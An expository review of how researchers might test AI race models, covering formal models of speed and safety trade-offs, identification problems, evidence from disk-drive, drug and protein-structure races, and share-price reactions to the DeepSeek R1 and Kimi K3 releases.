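# Testing whether AI developers and states race: research designs and their identification problems

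## What race models predict and what a test of them needs

In an AI race, companies or states each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before the others do. Researchers have studied such races with formal models since at least 2013, and most of the models predict that a competitor that fears losing will hurry and take less care. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued for slowing work on the most capable systems so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe an obstacle to slowing down, which is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it holds back.

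Testing whether developers and states behave as race models predict is hard because other causes can produce the same behavior. Two companies that release powerful systems a week apart may be racing, or the timing may be similar because they bought the same new chips in the same spring.

### A simple race

A race model is a set of assumptions about who is competing, what each competitor can choose and what each wants. Usually the competitors choose how fast to go and how careful to be, the first to finish gets most of the prize, and going faster raises the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own.

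*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and very simple race model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower the score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A successful winner gets 1, a disaster gives everyone 0, and a team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

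Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, where *e* is enmity, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in *n* if there are *n* teams, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that value exceeds 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team settles on a safety level of one half, and half of all such races end in disaster. With five teams, 80 per cent do. If there are two teams and enmity falls to one half, both choose full safety and the danger disappears.

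### Four hypotheses

A race hypothesis is a testable claim, drawn from a model of this kind, about how a developer or state reacts to its rivals. The claim closest to Armstrong and his co-authors' algebra is the *safety response*, in which an actor spends less time or effort on safety because of rivalry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a current model with the same core, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) When the same industry-wide pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains, in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026),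 that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

The *speed response* is the hypothesis that an actor develops or releases AI faster because a rival has advanced. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose their speed, and holds their safety effort fixed. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to research on more capable systems, and finishing earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. With Gan's illustrative numbers, three competing labs devote 50 per cent of their computing power to that research and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months.

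Both responses depend on *payoff rivalry*, the hypothesis that one actor's advance lowers what its rivals stand to gain. Armstrong and his co-authors represent it with an enmity term. Fudenberg and Koh build it directly into profits, so a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

The *position effect*, the last of the four, is the hypothesis that an actor's risk-taking depends on whether it is ahead or behind. The models disagree about how. Armstrong and colleagues find that if teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut the most corners, but if everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes risks when the runner-up is close. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, get a related result for states. A state that learns its rival's strength may feel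 less pressure if the gap is wide, or drop its precautions if it is narrow. In the model of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile. A capable and very hostile laggard takes risks, in which case the shared danger falls once it has caught up. They compare it to a runner near the finish who is behind but not hopelessly beaten, and so is tempted to cut a corner. Players in the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) leaned towards the unsafe option when they were behind, which fits only some of these models.

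### Where theory leaves the sign open

Theory does not fix the direction of each effect, so a test has to measure direction as well as size. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) provides the clearest illustration. In its model, two firms each decide whether to launch an AI product now or test it for one period and perhaps launch later. Launching reveals whether the product is safe. A firm that launches alone keeps the larger share of the market if its product turns out safe and the rival follows.

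The table below uses illustrative numbers in the model's formulas. The technology is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the two firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe product earns 100 per period, and an unsafe one costs 120 in liability. If both firms launch at once, they split either amount equally. Each cell gives a firm's expected payoff over the two periods.

| Share an early launcher keeps | Unsafe products that testing catches | Both launch now | One launches, the other waits | Both wait | What the firms do |
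|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | all | 20 each | 30 and 10 | 25 each | both launch now |
| 65% | all | 20 each | 22.5 and 17.5 | 25 each | both launch or both wait |
| 55% | 70% | 20 each | 17.5 and 22.5 | 9.7 each | one launches, the other waits |

In the top row, both firms would be better off if both waited, but each has an incentive to launch, as in popular accounts of a race to the bottom. In the middle row, each firm wants to do whatever the other does, so identical firms facing identical risks may rush or hold back, and neither the technology nor the market determines which. In the bottom row, the head start is worth little and testing is patchy, so a firm does better to let its rival launch first and find out whether the system is dangerous. A rival's launch then makes a firm *less* eager to launch. It also raises the waiting firm's payoff from 9.7 to 22.5, which is the opposite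 of payoff rivalry.

Gan's model has a different ambiguity. If one lab slows down slightly, the others also slow down when the prize is large compared with what each lab is worth without it, and speed up when the prize is small. With three labs, the response changes direction when the prize is three times that value, which is exactly Gan's baseline. There the labs race hard, yet a small change in one lab's pace doesn't change the others', although a large slowdown does make them slow down. This seems to be an underrated difficulty for empirical work. A researcher who found that labs don't respond to small changes in each other's pace would have evidence against the speed response, but could not conclude that competition has no effect on how fast the labs go.

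The models also disagree about how danger affects racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk of disaster is low, racing at top speed is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is impossible. When the risk is high, perpetual racing is unsustainable, and in between, both racing and restraint can persist. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a bigger catastrophe deters nobody, because a catastrophe that falls on winner and loser alike affects both payoffs equally and cancels out of the decision whether to go first. Tan assumes that the winner takes everything and that a race is already under way, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Developers who did not slow down after an alarming safety result would fit Tan's model, but they would also fit Fudenberg and Koh's if they thought the risk was low.

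### Two equations

Suppose, all the same, that a researcher wants to test the plainest claim, that labs speed up when rivals do. Write the speed of lab A as

A's speed = *a* + *b* × (B's speed) + *c* × (common shock) + A's error

and the speed of lab B as the mirror image:

B's speed = *a* + *b* × (A's speed) + *c* × (common shock) + B's error

The constant *a* is the normal pace. The speed response, *b*, is how much one lab speeds up for each unit the other speeds up. A common shock is an event, such as a new chip or training method, that changes the pace of all rivals at once without any of them reacting to another, and *c* measures the size of that effect. The errors cover whatever affects only one lab, such as a failed training run or a lucky hire.

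In the first of two imaginary worlds, labs react to each other with *b* = ½ and there are no common shocks. Speed is measured as the difference from the normal pace, and a coin toss decides whether each lab's error is +3 or −3. If both draw +3, each speed must equal 3 plus half of the other, so both speeds are 6. If A draws +3 and B draws −3, their speeds are 2 and −2. In the second world, labs ignore each other, so *b* = 0. A common shock of +4 or −4 hits both labs (with *c* = 1), and each also has its own error of +2 or −2.

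| | Labs react, no shock | Shock, no reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Speed response *b* | ½ | 0 |
| Common shock | none | +4 or −4 |
| Each lab's error | +3 or −3 | +2 or −2 |
| Variance of each lab's speed | 20 | 20 |
| Covariance of the two speeds | 16 | 16 |
| Correlation | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The correlation and the spread are the same in both worlds. With coin tosses, enough data would still distinguish them, because certain pairs of speeds occur in only one world. If normally distributed errors and shocks of the same variance replace the coin tosses, the data have the same distribution in both worlds, and no number of years of data can distinguish them.

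Economists call this a problem of identification, the problem of showing that the data could have arisen from the claimed cause and not from its alternatives. The common shock is a confound, something other than the claimed cause that would produce the same pattern. Another is the product cycle, each developer's own timetable of training, testing and launching. Two firms with similar timetables will release close together even if neither reads the other's announcements.

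The problem remains without the shock. In the reacting world, a researcher who fits a straight line predicting A's speed from B's gets a slope of 0.8, although the true response is 0.5. B's speed partly reflects A's good luck, because B reacted to it, so the slope includes that luck as if it were B's influence on A. This is simultaneity, in which each lab's speed is partly a cause and partly an effect of the other's. Reverse causation alone can be worse. If B reacts to A with the same strength of ½, A ignores B, and the errors stay at ±3, the line still has a slope of 0.4, although B has no effect on A. Knowing who moved first is of limited help, because B may have launched on Monday in the expectation that A would launch on Thursday.

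The researcher wants to know how fast A would have gone if B had not advanced and everything else had stayed the same. Nobody observes this counterfactual. The best available substitute is a rival shock, an unexpected change in one competitor's position that doesn't directly affect the other. Suppose an outside accident adds 3 to B's error and leaves A's unchanged. If the labs react to each other, B speeds up by 4 and A by 2, and dividing A's change by B's recovers the true response of ½. If they only share common shocks, B speeds up by 3 and A's speed doesn't change. A rival shock separates these two explanations, which no amount of ordinary data could do.

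The accident must affect A only through its effect on B, which is a hard condition to meet in a small industry. If B loses a chip order and the manufacturer sells the chips to A, A will speed up because it has more chips, whether or not it is racing B.

Even a perfect estimate of how fast labs move may not show why they move at that speed. In Gan's model, the pace of a race reveals only the product of the prize's size and how much winning it depends on being early. A huge prize that depends little on speed can therefore produce the same pace as a modest prize that depends heavily on it, though the two cases would call for rather different remedies.

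### Beliefs, words and conduct

The equations concern what labs do. Much of the available evidence concerns something else.

Share prices reflect what investors believe about future profits. An event study, which compares prices in a short window around an event with what they would otherwise have been, can therefore provide evidence of payoff rivalry, or at least of investors' belief in it. It cannot show that anyone at the rival firm worked faster. A rival's share price can also rise despite payoff rivalry. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α exceeds β, so that equal progress by both firms makes both richer. If A's release convinces investors that B will soon have the same capability, B's shares can rise.

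Executives' public statements are another kind of evidence. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis answered "I think so," and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), a companion model, opens with this exchange because it matches the model's high-risk case, in which a firm prefers to stop only if its rival stops. But economists call such remarks cheap talk, because an executive who meant to race regardless could have given the same answer without penalty. A firm can also warn about a race sincerely while taking part in it. Bueno de Mesquita points out, in the UChicago Harris summary, that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. A call for regulation therefore doesn't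 distinguish a committed racer from a worried bystander.

The hypotheses are about developers' conduct, which outsiders see only in part. They see release dates, but mostly not how capable a lab's unreleased systems are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* argues that a firm that can build up a hidden lead has more reason to break a tacit truce. Competitors also have only partial information, and they act on what they suspect. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb. American scientists pressed on in part because they did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. A researcher studying that race would need to compare American effort with what the Americans believed about German progress, rather than with the actual progress.

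## Earlier technology races: disk drives, drugs and protein structures

Economists were testing models of technology races decades before the current competition in AI, in fields with much better records. Disk-drive makers sell products whose capabilities anyone can measure. Drug companies have to disclose their clinical trials, and biologists upload finished work to a public archive that scores its quality. Even with these records, researchers had trouble distinguishing races from behavior that only resembles them, and how they handled this problem gives a standard for judging the AI studies.

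### Leaders and followers

The position effect has an older counterpart in the economics of research and development. In some models, a firm that falls behind invests less and falls further behind, so the race is effectively decided early. In others, including those of the economist Jennifer Reinganum, the leader has less reason to innovate because a new product would partly replace its existing sales. Lerner (1997) tested these competing predictions on makers of hard disk drives in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*.

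The disk drive industry suits the question because it has a simple measure of progress: areal density, the amount of data a drive stores per square inch of disk. A firm's position is the gap in density between its best drive and the best on the market, and a firm innovates when it improves on its own best. Lerner found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's models predict.

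But catching up may be easier than leading, whether or not anyone is racing. A follower can copy a design that is already on sale. The product cycle creates the same pattern, since the leader is often the firm that launched most recently, and its next model is not due for a while. Lerner controlled for technological opportunity (the room for improvement), shortages of finance, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The more telling evidence is that the effect was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers, and when there were many entrants. In both cases a firm has less reason to watch any particular rival. Copying would presumably be just as easy, so the weaker effect is some evidence of racing.

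In the disk drive industry, firms that led in areal density one year were less likely to advance the next year than the firms right behind them. But stragglers stayed in business longer than they would have in a winner-take-all race.

### Investing at the same time

Besides each firm's position, a researcher wants to know whether firms invest *because* their rivals do. Cockburn and Henderson (1994) examined this in *Racing To Invest*, using internal data on individual research programmes at 10 major drug companies. Programme-level data matter because two companies may compete fiercely over one disease and not at all over another, which comparing their total research budgets would hide. The Sloan Foundation and four pharmaceutical companies funded the study.

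Companies that invest heavily in the same disease in the same year may be racing, or they may all be responding to a common shock, such as a biological discovery. Researchers can separate these explanations by removing the effect of the discovery and checking whether the companies' investments still move together. In the two imaginary worlds of the previous section, removing the common shock would reduce the correlation from 0.8 to zero where labs ignore each other, and leave it at 0.8 where they react to each other. After controlling for technological opportunity, Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation between rivals' drug investments, which looks much more like the world where labs ignore each other.

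How far to trust this depends on how well the control captures scientific opportunity, which nobody can observe directly. If the measure misses some news that all the companies had, the remaining correlation will look like racing even though it isn't. If it partly counts the rivals' own activity, as a tally of new patents in the field would, it will remove real reactions to rivals along with the common shock.

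As Cockburn and Henderson point out, a weak correlation has explanations other than an absence of strategy. Companies that are already racing at a steady pace may have little to react to from one year to the next, and in Gan's baseline case labs race hard without responding to small changes. Some companies may match a rival's investment while others give up and move to another disease, and the two reactions would cancel out in the average.

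### A rival's failed trial

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) avoids some of these problems by using the failure of rival drugs as a shock. The data cover 10,639 projects, each a drug for a particular disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. In an average quarter, companies abandoned 1.2 per cent of these projects. Krieger measured how much that rate changed in the two quarters after a competitor dropped a project.

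When a rival's drug fails, the remaining companies have one fewer competitor and a larger prize to win, so payoff rivalry predicts that they will be keener to carry on. But if the failed drug worked in the same way as a company's own, the failure also suggests that the company's drug may fail. Krieger separated these two effects by sorting rivals according to whether they were treating the same disease and whether they used the same mechanism, meaning the same action on the same molecule in the body.

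| What the failed rival shared | Effect of losing a competitor | Effect of the warning | Change in the rate of abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease only | carry on | none | −5% (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Disease and mechanism | carry on | quit | +109% |
| Mechanism only | none | quit | +17% |

The warning had a clearly stronger effect than the larger prize. When Krieger pooled all rivals, the change was a rise of about 1 per cent, also indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that drug companies ignore each other.

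The middle row describes cases like Incyte's. In spring 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat, which blocked an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and gave epacodastat's failure as a reason, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug.

Drugs with the same mechanism might also fail at about the same time because the mechanism doesn't work. Each company could then be responding to a common shock, seen in its own disappointing results, rather than learning from its rivals. Krieger checked for this in several ways. Abandonment did not rise significantly in the three quarters before a rival's announcement. The results were much the same among projects in their first six or eight quarters, when most companies had not yet finished a trial, since the median phase II trial lasts ten quarters. They also held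 up when Krieger left out projects that were close to the end of their own trials. Independent boards do review interim results and can stop a trial early, so common shocks may still explain a little of the effect, but it's hard to see how they could produce a doubling.

Krieger did find payoff rivalry where it should be strongest, in the half of projects with the fewest competitors for the same disease. Companies there were significantly less likely to quit after a rival with a different mechanism failed. Krieger found no clear effect in crowded markets, presumably because losing one competitor out of twenty hardly changes the expected payoff.

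Krieger measures whether a company carries on, so the study provides little evidence about how fast or how carefully it works. The study's main lesson for AI is that a lab that speeds up after a competitor's breakthrough may be afraid of losing, or may have just learned that an approach works. Krieger could tell these apart only because some drug companies target the same disease through different mechanisms. But the leading AI developers use broadly similar methods and sell to similar customers, which puts nearly every rival in the middle row of the table. Krieger also notes that successes are harder to study than failures, because companies tend to reveal them over several announcements, and most of the news in an AI race is about successes.

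### Rushed work on proteins

None of these three studies measured how carefully the competitors worked. The closest thing to a test of the safety response comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They grow a crystal of the protein, expose it to X-rays and fit a model of its atoms to the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystal and the fitting usually gives a better structure, but it gives another team time to publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether competition makes the structures worse.

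In their model, a scientist chooses how long to work on a project, *m*. The project has a potential *P*, which is how important a perfect version would be, and a quality *Q*(*m*), which rises with time but ever more slowly. Let π be the probability of finishing first and *r* the rate at which delay reduces the value of a result. The scientist picks *m* to maximise

e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [π × (credit for first place) + (1 − π) × (credit for second place)]

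Working longer raises *Q* but lowers π. The potential *P* multiplies the whole payoff, so importance alone gives the scientist no reason to hurry. But more people invest in starting an important project, so each of them is more likely to have a competitor, and waiting becomes riskier.

A numerical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose quality is 1 − e^(−*m*) with *m* in years, *r* is 0.1, second place earns half the credit of first, and a rival's starting date is equally likely to fall at any time within a year of the scientist's own. A scientist with no possible rival works for 2.4 years and achieves 91 per cent of the project's potential. These figures fall to 1.6 years and 80 per cent if there is an even chance of a rival, and to 1.2 years and 70 per cent if a rival is certain. Second place does earn something in reality. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards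 for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a protein structure got less attention than the winners but were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish.

The model explains why the test uses a project's predicted importance as a stand-in for competition. Teams keep their projects secret, so a team hurries because of the rivals it expects, whether or not those rivals exist. Researchers can observe only the races that happened. Hill and Stein counted a race when two teams solved a near-identical protein and the losing team had already uploaded its structure by the time the winner's came out. This count misses every team that rushed for fear of a competitor that did not exist.

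Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure in its first three years, using only facts known beforehand, such as the organism, the gene, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They used a statistical procedure to choose the useful predictors from more than 4,000 such facts. The predictions accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in the structures' actual rankings. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th.

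The quality scores come from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where scientists deposit their structures. The archive calculates or checks the scores itself, so scientists cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three scores: the level of detail in the X-ray data, the model's fit to data held back for testing, and the share of the protein's chain bent at implausible angles. These measure how well a team did the work, regardless of the protein's importance. The archive also records when the team collected its X-ray data and when it uploaded the structure, which gives a partial measure of time spent. This measure excludes the time spent growing the crystal, which is often the slowest step.

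Among 16,215 structures from ordinary university and industry laboratories, the important ones were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from a base rate of about 6 per cent. Teams finished the important structures about two and a half months sooner, and these structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

### Are important proteins simply harder?

All of that could happen without any rushing. If the proteins that interest people most are also the most difficult, their structures will be worse even if every team takes its time. Hill and Stein treat this as the main threat to their argument.

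Hill and Stein first adjusted for size, because big proteins are harder to crystallise and to model. Adding size to the analysis raised the share of variation in quality explained from 7 to 21 per cent, but reduced the estimated effect of importance by only about a tenth, so important proteins do not seem to be harder in that respect. They also compared projects led by the same senior scientist, and most of the difference in quality remained, so it is not just due to careless people choosing important topics. But a protein can be difficult for reasons other than its size, and crystallographers often can't say in advance which proteins will fail to crystallise.

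The next step was to find scientists who work on similar proteins but have less reason to race. Structural-genomics groups are publicly funded consortia that try to cover the whole range of protein shapes. They aim to get structures into the archive, and only 19 per cent of their structures have an associated publication, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories. If important proteins are simply harder to work on, they should be harder for these groups too.

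| | Other laboratories | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures | 16,215 | 4,219 |
| Quality of important structures relative to unimportant ones (standard deviations) | −0.65 | −0.26 |
| Time spent on important structures relative to unimportant ones | about 2½ months less | slightly more |

The difference of 0.39 standard deviations is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of how much competition lowers quality. The consortia and the other teams did equally good work on unimportant proteins, but the other teams' quality fell further as importance rose, as we would expect if teams rush when they expect competitors. The consortia's quality fell about 40 per cent as much, although they had little reason to race. Hill and Stein suggest that important proteins may be somewhat harder, or that the consortia may care a little about being first. If the consortia do care, 0.39 understates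 the effect of competition, and Hill and Stein call it a likely lower bound.

That conclusion assumes that difficulty rises with importance at the same rate in both groups, which there is some reason to doubt. The consortia chose their own targets, which were smaller and less studied on average. If they tended to pass over important proteins that wouldn't crystallise, the quality of their work would fall less with importance even without races. Adjusting for size barely changes the estimate, which is reassuring, but this kind of selection need not depend on size.

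The direct measure of competition is also a problem, because structures in observed races were no lower in quality than the rest. Hill and Stein attribute this to noise in the measure. They therefore used whether the protein was human as an instrument, meaning something that makes a race more likely without affecting quality in other ways. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, because of their medical uses, and are if anything slightly simpler. The estimate implies that this extra competition lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations. It also implies that going from no chance of a race to a certain one would lower quality by 7 standard deviations, and using predicted importance as the instrument instead more than doubles that figure. Hill and Stein acknowledge that such effects lie far outside anything in the data, which makes the direction of the effect easier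 to believe than its size.

A survey experiment removes the question of difficulty. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told a random half that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and told the rest that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4 per cent lower. The results were similar across 8,237 scientists in several fields, although fewer than one in ten of those contacted completed the survey. The projects were imaginary, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks.

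The evidence that competition makes scientists hurry is strong, and the evidence that it makes their work worse is fairly good. The survey rules out difficulty as the explanation for worse work, but it records only intentions. The archive records real work, and its results agree with the survey's, though they don't quite rule out difficulty. Much of the damage was temporary, because later teams produced better versions that closed about three quarters of the gap. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the work cannot be redone after a disaster.

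### What these fields had

These tests were possible because each field contained many separate races. Krieger studied 325 disease categories, and Hill and Stein studied thousands of proteins, so when a shock hit one race, they could compare it with others that the shock had not hit. AI has a handful of leading developers in what may be a single race, and a common shock can reach all of them within months.

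Disk drives also had a public measure of who was ahead. Benchmark scores provide a similar measure for AI systems on sale, but not for unreleased ones. Protein structures had a quality score that the researchers who determined them could not influence, and AI safety work has no equivalent.

The comparison group may be the hardest part of Hill and Stein's design to replace in a study of AI. They could compare racing laboratories with consortia that did the same work but cared much less about publishing first. It is difficult to name a frontier AI developer that cares so little about being first.

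## Share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

If payoff rivalry is real, an AI developer's shares should fall when investors learn that a rival has advanced. Share prices are public and exact, unlike most data on AI developers. But they also respond to wars, interest rates and the price of memory chips, so a researcher has to work out how much of a fall the rival's model release caused.

Two Chinese releases show how hard that is. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters, although Moonshot planned to publish K3's only after launch.

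### How an event study works

Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe the usual procedure for an event study. The researcher chooses the event and the window, the days in which prices should react to it. The next step is to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, by fitting a straight line to its returns (its percentage price changes) over an earlier period. The line gives an expected return for each day in the window:

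expected return = usual drift + sensitivity × market return

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, the part that general market movements do not explain. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over the window and tests whether the total is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose a share has no drift and a sensitivity to the market of 1.5. On the first day of a two-day window the market falls by 2 per cent, so the share's expected return is −3 per cent. The share actually falls by 10 per cent, so its abnormal return is −7 per cent. If its abnormal return on the second day is −2 per cent, the total is −9 per cent. If the share's daily abnormal returns have had a standard deviation of 3 per cent and are independent, the standard deviation over two days is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 per cent, and the total is 2.1 standard deviations below zero. With normally distributed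 returns, a movement that large, up or down, would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

### What rivals' shares should do

Johannesson and his co-authors give two examples in which a company's shares rose, one after a rival's setback and the other after a rival's success. In July 2020, the chipmaker Intel announced long delays to its next manufacturing process, and the shares of its competitor AMD rose. This is payoff rivalry, in which one firm's setback improves the other's prospects. In June 2021, American regulators approved Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Eli Lilly was developing a similar drug, and its shares rose along with Biogen's because investors thought regulators would now view Lilly's drug more favorably. Krieger found the same mixture of effects in drug trials, where a rival's failure removes a competitor but may also be a warning.

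An AI release can contain several kinds of news at once. The table shows how one would expect share prices to move if investors learned only one kind from the release.

| What investors learn | Rival developers | Chipmakers | Firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival will take customers | fall | little change | little change |
| AI is more useful than they thought | rise | rise | rise |
| Good models need fewer chips | either way | fall | rise |
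| Unrelated bad news, such as a war | fall | fall | fall |

Growth in the market can hide payoff rivalry. If a release takes 5 per cent off a competitor's expected profits but convinces investors that the whole industry will earn 5 per cent more, the competitor's shares will hardly move. Shares can also fall without payoff rivalry, because of unrelated bad news or, if the researcher counts chipmakers among the rivals, because investors expect lower demand for chips.

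*Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* (Terada, 2025) found that the release of ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on the shares of Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft. When Microsoft and Apple built OpenAI's technology into their own products, their shares rose. Terada concludes that OpenAI complements these companies more than it competes with them. But investors may not yet have seen what ChatGPT would become, in which case their reaction is weak evidence about rivalry.

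### The two reactions

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared the two episodes for the Bank of Italy. Each return below is the change from the closing price on the window's first day to the closing price on its last, so the DeepSeek return covers one trading day, Monday 27 January, and the Kimi return covers two.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24 to 27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15 to 17 July 2026 |
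|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |

The American market fell by the same amount both times, but different companies bore the losses. Taboga's explanation starts with DeepSeek's price of $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek also put the cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million. Investors who had expected every leading model to need vast numbers of chips therefore had reason to expect Nvidia to sell fewer. Nvidia doesn't compete with DeepSeek, so the fall in its share price is not evidence of payoff rivalry. Shares in Meta, Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models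 that compete with DeepSeek's, rose.

Investors may also have been wrong about demand for chips. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, more than three times the price of GLM-5.2, the best model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. But K3 was close to the best American models, and until its release GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model on a widely used index of benchmarks. Taboga argues that investors learned of another credible supplier charging an existing price, which hurt companies that sold similar products and little else. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models, but they have large businesses that can make money from AI whoever builds the best model.

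This looks much more like payoff rivalry than the DeepSeek reaction does. But the contrast between the two episodes is weaker than it appears in the table, because Zhipu and MiniMax had no share price in January 2025. R1 may have lowered their value just as much, but the fall would not have been observable.

### Why these are only descriptions

Taboga calls the figures unadjusted returns and does not try to isolate the effect of either release. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows. The Kimi window also overlapped with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran.

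Semiconductor shares had begun to fall before K3 came out. Jiang (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, described losses across chip designers and equipment makers on 13 July. On 16 July the Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix was down 12 per cent, according to a headline in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. There was other bad news by the time Hong Kong opened the next morning. 金融界's *港股开盘* (2026), a Hong Kong market report, listed a fifth consecutive night of American strikes on Iran and a Federal Reserve official's call for higher interest rates.

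Taboga points out that the true effect of a release could be larger than the unadjusted fall, because other news can offset that effect as well as add to it.

The choice of event window is a further problem. R1 came out on 20 January, but Taboga's window opens at the close of trading on the 24th, because market commentary placed the reaction after that. This is reasonable, since adoption figures and outside analyses took a few days to circulate. But a researcher who looks for a reaction in the days when prices moved will usually find one. If a share has a 5 per cent chance of an unusually large fall on any ordinary day, a test applied to the worst of five days would give a false alarm about 23 per cent of the time. A 17 per cent fall in a company as large as Nvidia is too extreme to explain this way, but smaller reactions may not be.

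Adjusting for market returns doesn't settle the matter either. If we subtract the S&P 500's return, assuming Nvidia moves one-for-one with the index, Nvidia's abnormal return is −15.5 per cent in the DeepSeek window and −3.1 per cent in the Kimi window. If we instead subtract the return on the SOX index of chip companies, the figures are −7.9 per cent and +1.2 per cent, so Nvidia did slightly better than other chip companies after K3. Neither benchmark is clearly right. Subtracting the S&P 500's return does not remove a general fall in chip shares, while subtracting the SOX's return removes part of DeepSeek's effect if its release caused that fall. Johannesson and colleagues warn about this contamination, which grows more likely as AI news affects more industries. They suggest leaving affected companies out of the index or trying several indices.

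### Zhipu's fall, worked through

Zhipu's fall is the largest and the best candidate for payoff rivalry. According to *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* ("Zhipu's crash: Kimi was only the fuse"; 张, 2026), Moonshot released K3 in the early hours of 17 July, Beijing time. Hong Kong's trading day on 16 July was over by then. Taboga's window begins at the close on 15 July, so it includes a full day of Hong Kong trading before the release.

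Zhipu's shares fell by 28.49 per cent on 17 July, according to 金融界's *港股收评* (2026). Taboga's table gives a two-day loss of 35.1 per cent, so the shares must have fallen by about 9 per cent on 16 July. 每日经济新闻's *港股人工智能概念股走低 智谱跌超7%* (2026) reported them down 7.3 per cent early that morning. Unless word of K3 had leaked, about a quarter of the two-day loss came too early to be a reaction to it.

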